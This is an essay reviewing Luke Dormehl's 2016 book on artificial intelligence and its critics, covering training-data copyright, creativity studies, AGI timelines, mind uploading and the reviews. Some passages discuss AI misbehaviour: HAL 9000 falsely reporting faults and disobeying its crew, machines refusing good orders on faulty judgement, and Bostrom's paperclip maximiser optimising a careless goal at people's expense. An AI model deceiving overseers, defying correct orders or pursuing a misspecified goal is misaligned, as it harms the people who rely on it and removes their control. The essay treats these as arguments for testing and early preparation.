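Translations are harder to price than oil because they aren't interchangeable and using one doesn't use it up. Removing Luetzen's books from millions of documents would hardly change Google's output, so by that measure her work is worth close to nothing. The same is true of every other translator, yet without all of them the statistical system would have had nothing to learn from. A fair price therefore has to be at least partly collective. Users of these systems may also have a claim, since Yanisky-Ravid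 and Martens, writing on copyright in online translation, count them as suppliers of data too.

Courts began putting figures on such claims in 2025, though not quite for what Dormehl had in mind. In June a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but that it could not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for pirating roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a book owes its author nothing more for training on it. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so it would do little for most Danish translators.

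Elsewhere rights holders did better. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over German song lyrics that its models had memorised. That autumn Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner Music with its rival Suno, and both settlements included licences for future services. Large catalogues can evidently get a price for their data. An individual translator has much less to bargain with, which is why the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued for "data dignity", the idea that people should get credit and payment for what they contribute. Lanier discusses it with Eagleman (2025), in *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?*

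### When talent becomes common

The blogger at Doubt the Experts makes a different complaint, which payment would not settle. Talent brings status because few people have it. If machines make it common, the blogger argues, human talent will lose its value, and the great strokes of genius may come to look like "lucky stumbles by feeble brains". Dormehl seems oblivious to this risk.

I would separate the money from the admiration.

 

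Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new to history helps with the second point. In Boden's view, a twelve-year-old who had never read *Macbeth* and compared sleep to knitting would still be creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. The same should hold if a machine had made it first. But nobody becomes famous for an idea that is new only to them, so the blogger is probably right about status.

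The worry about money has come up in court. In a 2025 case that authors brought against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that AI could flood the market with competing works, and that this would often make unlicensed training unlawful. The authors lost largely because they had not produced evidence of such flooding.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some alone and others with the option of getting ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most and high scorers gained little, so the gap between them narrowed, much as the blogger would expect. The AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

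In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages without knowing which were written by humans. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine versions, by a clear margin for likeness to the author and a narrower one for writing quality. The median cost was $81 per author.

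That is a far stronger result than a bank heist that merely works as a story, although 450 words is much shorter than a novel. In Boden's terms, the models were exploring styles that 50 people had already invented, and the researchers did not ask the models to invent a new one.

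## Long-term AI risk in the book, and what reviewers made of the whole

Dormehl's last two chapters are mostly about machines that did not exist in 2016, unlike the software in his chapters on gadgets, work and creativity. The book also opens with a fictional machine.

Dormehl borrows a scene from *2001* in which HAL 9000, a spaceship's computer, reports that vital components are about to fail. The crew test them and find nothing wrong, but HAL replies that it is incapable of error. Dormehl writes that people long thought of AI as a faint threat safely confined to science fiction. Now, he says, it has "stepped out of cinemas and paperback novels and into reality". His examples, which include self-driving cars, share trading, translation and drug research, have little in common with HAL.

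HAL would also have made a good warning about ordinary software. Before the computer turns murderous, the crew's lives depend on a machine whose judgement they have begun to doubt, and Narrow AI can put people in the same position. At least some of the risks in the book had already caused harm by 2016. Library Journal's review of the print edition mentions that Dormehl covers a stock market crash caused by machine trading, presumably the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The reviewer adds that such dangers multiply as people link more devices through the internet.

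### What Dormehl expected of AGI

Dormehl introduces artificial general intelligence (AGI) after discussing warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Part of the passage appears in *artificial general intelligence*, a page of book extracts on Edward Betts's website. Hawking had raised the alarm in 2014 alongside the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, according to Brookings. Dormehl interprets some of the dangers as less alarming than they sound. Machines that manipulate human leaders, for instance, could just mean assistants that take over important tasks, and people have wanted AI weapons almost since the field began. But he accepts that Hawking and Musk were talking about AGI, and says that every application in the book up to that point is Narrow AI.

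Dormehl blames films and novels for the belief that AGI will arrive at a single "tipping point", announced by a message on Mark Zuckerberg's screen. He told Cocking much the same in 2016. Depending on the definition, he did not expect the Singularity by 2025 or by 2045, the date Ray Kurzweil favours, and he suspected it would be "more like a Plurality". He didn't explain the word, but presumably meant machines would overtake people at different skills at different times.

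He doubted the early dates for two reasons. He said some theorists assume that human-level intelligence requires only a neural network as big as a brain, or only combining many separate skills performed at human level, and he thought both ideas too simple. He was also unconvinced that most researchers were aiming for AGI.

The second reason was weak even in 2016. Russell told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that "AGI" was a recent name for what the field had always called artificial intelligence. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* reports that DeepMind, a London company that features in Dormehl's book, put AGI in the first line of its business plan. Its founders also told potential investors that the research could be dangerous, and Google was pursuing the company by the end of 2013. One well-funded group can build a technology even if most researchers prefer to work on something else.

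### Uploaded minds and machine rights

Mind uploading is a proposal to copy a person's mind from the brain into a computer. The most direct method, whole brain emulation, would record how a brain's cells connect and then run a model of them. A brain has about 85 billion neurons, each with perhaps a thousand connections. To convey this scale, Calum Chace asks readers of *Surviving AI* to imagine that everyone in New York holds a thousand strings leading to a thousand other people, that each string carries two hundred signals a second, and that the city is ten thousand times larger.

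The Irish Catholic's review presents uploading as the last step after scientists fully understand the brain, which it says is still far off. Supporters of emulation think they could upload a brain without fully understanding it. In *Singularity Rising*, James Miller compares emulation to playing an old Atari game on a modern computer. The emulator only has to imitate the console, and the person running it need not know why the game has blue dots. Uploading by this method depends less on a complete theory of the mind, but someone would still have to find out which details of a brain matter before leaving any out.

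Dormehl interviewed believers in mind uploading, including Ken Hayworth, who told him that it was possible and worth working towards. The blogger at Doubt the Experts, who reports this, would rather die than be uploaded. In the introduction Dormehl promises "uploaded consciousnesses designed to speak to you from beyond the grave", which conflates programs that imitate the dead with emulations of their brains. A program trained on a dead woman's letters and messages could talk to her family in her style without anyone scanning her brain. Even a perfect emulation would leave open whether she had survived or been replaced by a good copy.

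Kurzweil's review says that the book ends with conscious AIs that will "demand and/or deserve" rights. A machine's demands don't settle whether it deserves rights, because any programmer can write software that demands them, and a machine that could suffer might have no way to ask. Intelligence doesn't settle it either. Many philosophers believe that a system could match people at every task without having any experiences.

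The Irish Catholic also asks whether a machine could learn to follow human morals and whether it could refuse a human order. A machine with decent morals would have to refuse some orders, such as one to poison a reservoir. But HAL also disobeys its crew, and a machine that can refuse a wicked order can refuse a good one if its judgement is faulty. This is a reason to test a machine's judgement before relying on it, whether or not the machine is conscious.

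### The case for present effects first

In his HRZone article, Dormehl calls the story of self-aware computers taking over the world a "Hollywood fantasy" and says the "real imminent threat" of automation is to employment. According to Mal Warwick on Books, Dormehl's book describes speculation about where AGI might lead as interesting "but ultimately the stuff of science fiction for now". Warwick's own conclusion is that it makes more sense to worry about displaced workers. Dormehl told Cocking that since AI was not yet on a level with people, the more important question was whether it should augment or replace them.

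He reasons that AGI is far away while present AI is already changing people's lives, so the present effects should come first. Gary Marcus, a psychologist whom Warwick quotes, gave good grounds for thinking that AGI is far away. He argued in 2012 that a better ladder does not get anyone to the moon, and later that deep learning mainly helped with perception, a small part of human intelligence.

But "imminent" describes when a danger will arrive, not how bad it will be or how long people need to prepare. If a flood is fifty years off and a sea wall takes five years to build, a town can reasonably repair its roads first. If the wall takes fifty years, the town has to start both now. Dormehl's ranking therefore depends on a fairly reliable estimate of when AGI will come, and a reason to think that preparation will take less time.

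Estimates at the time were not reliable. James Barrat asked roughly 200 people at an AGI conference when AGI would arrive, and 42% said by 2030 and another 25% said by 2050. People who attend such conferences are probably more optimistic than most, so Dormehl could fairly discount the result, but it is hard to see how he could reduce the chance to zero. Suppose preparation takes 15 years and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within that time. Even people who start today then have a 10% chance of being too late. Those who wait ten years will be too late if AGI arrives within the next 25 years.

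In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that a later arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be preferable because it leaves more time to solve the control problem of making sure such a system does what people want. On this view, a delay is valuable only if people use it to work on that problem. Like Dormehl, Bostrom was skeptical of confident predictions about when AGI would arrive, and he observed that the expected date had receded by a year every year since the 1940s.

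Bostrom's worry also differs from the Hollywood one, because his machine needs neither hatred nor self-awareness. In his best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal sets no limit. NASA's antenna program, from the creativity chapter, optimised whatever the engineers' scoring rule rewarded, and a powerful enough machine with a careless rule would do the same on a much larger scale. Betts's website lists Bostrom and the paperclip maximiser among the subject terms for Dormehl's book, so he evidently knew of the argument when he wrote about robots and burning landmarks for HRZone.

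Dormehl could answer that early preparation is often wasted. Someone who worked out how to control Good Old-Fashioned AI in 1970 would have written safeguards for explicit rules and facts, and most of those safeguards would be useless for a neural network. This is a serious objection to detailed engineering plans, a weaker one to research on how to specify goals, and a very weak one to building laws and institutions, which can adapt to new designs.

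Dormehl's own remarks on the law give a reason not to wait. When Cocking asked him about a recent fatal Tesla crash, Dormehl said that such an accident had been inevitable and that self-driving cars would still end up safer than human drivers. He also said that people had often "woefully ignored" the ethical and legal side of AI. If lawmakers were late to prepare for a crash that everyone could foresee, they will probably be late to prepare for AGI too.

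### Shorter forecasts

Dormehl was right about 2025, but opinion about the risk had changed well before then. Quillette (2024) credits Bostrom's book more than any other with moving AI safety from "silly" to "serious". It also argues that OpenAI had since built two types of system Bostrom defined, an "oracle" that answers questions and a "genie" that carries out commands. Brookings notes that in 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

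By late 2026 many forecasters expected AGI within a few years. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If these forecasts are roughly right, anyone who followed Dormehl's advice to leave AGI for later has had about a decade less to prepare than they expected.

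Some scholars still treat the subject much as he did. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, connects speculation about AGI with science fiction and with opportunists seeking to profit from the turmoil around AI. This is surely partly true, since companies raise money on such promises. But a profit motive doesn't make a prediction false. Grba also says the speculation already influences research, industry and politics, which is a reason to examine it closely.

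Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a better case for attending to the present in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they urge institutional reform. Unlike Dormehl's ranking, theirs does not depend on AGI being far off. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which sounds rather like Dormehl's "Plurality". My reservation is that slow adoption by ordinary businesses offers little protection against an accident inside an AI company, or against a criminal who adopts the technology at once.

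### The reviews

Professional reviewers mostly agreed that the book is easy to read. Booklist called it an easy introduction, The Irish Catholic "accessible and congenial", and Library Journal "clearly written". Laffy, writing for the training trade, gave it four out of five and recommended it to lay readers.

The Spectator Australia's *Dancing with robots* (2016) is the most useful of the reviews because it compares Dormehl with two rivals. The reviewer found that Thomas Rid's *Rise of the Machines* wandered, and that Margaret Boden's short introduction to AI was crisp but too technical for general readers. The reviewer called Dormehl's book the "best bet" but criticised it for flaws such as padding the history. When Dormehl mentions the first AI conference, in 1956, he adds what Elvis Presley and Marilyn Monroe were doing that year. The reviewer was less dismissive of an AI revolution than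 Dormehl, and wrote that the forecasts might be premature, "but perhaps not".

The Kirkus review attributes Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* to deep learning, and the blogger at Doubt the Experts lists it among the successes of neural networks. Watson in fact combined many different techniques, as Chace points out in *The Economic Singularity*. Since both reviewers made nearly the same mistake, the book's explanation was probably not clear enough.

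Kurzweil was the reviewer most enthusiastic about Dormehl's grasp of the science. In *The New York Times* in March 2017, he called Dormehl a "rare lay person" who understood even the mathematics. Kurzweil could judge the history better than most because he had been "often in the very room", but he was hardly neutral. Marvin Minsky, a central figure in the story, had been his mentor for 54 years, and Kurzweil himself appears in the book. He also wrote *The Singularity Is Near* and worked for Google as a director of engineering. He praised Dormehl for staying "in the saddle" when he reaches uploading and conscious machines, two of Kurzweil's favourite subjects, but didn't mention that Dormehl doubted his date for the Singularity.

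Reviewers disagreed more about the book's mood. Library Journal's audiobook review calls Dormehl "definitely an optimist", which matches his "net positive" verdict on jobs, while Kirkus found his case "often disturbing". The summary service getAbstract says he "speculates with relish" about AI's wilder possibilities. The publishers probably encouraged the darker reading. The American blurb says a "possibly terrifying" future is much closer than many people imagine, and the British one mentions what happens when attempts to build smarter computers go wrong. Neither blurb indicates that Dormehl regarded such speculation as science fiction for now.

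Cocking (2016), reviewing the book for *Irish Tech News*, calls it "fascinating", but the review's first two paragraphs repeat the publisher's description almost word for word, including a grammatical slip. Cocking's independent verdict, "well written, readable", comes later and is a little less enthusiastic.

Penguin's page of praise quotes The Spectator's recommendation but leaves out the next sentence, which mentions minor flaws. Publishers often trim reviews this way. The page also quotes Leander Kahney, who says the book "tells you everything you need to know", and identifies him only as the author of a book on Apple's chief designer. Kahney and Dormehl were colleagues at Cult of Mac, and Dormehl thanks him in the acknowledgements as its publisher.

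The personal blogs apparently had no such ties, and they disagreed. Warwick gave the book five stars and called it an "outstanding survey". The blogger at Doubt the Experts, who also criticised the chapters on jobs and creativity, thought the book covered a broad field without much depth and dealt only briefly with the risks of AI and the moral and legal questions around it. The blogger still found it informative, and useful for their own "rudimentary purposes".
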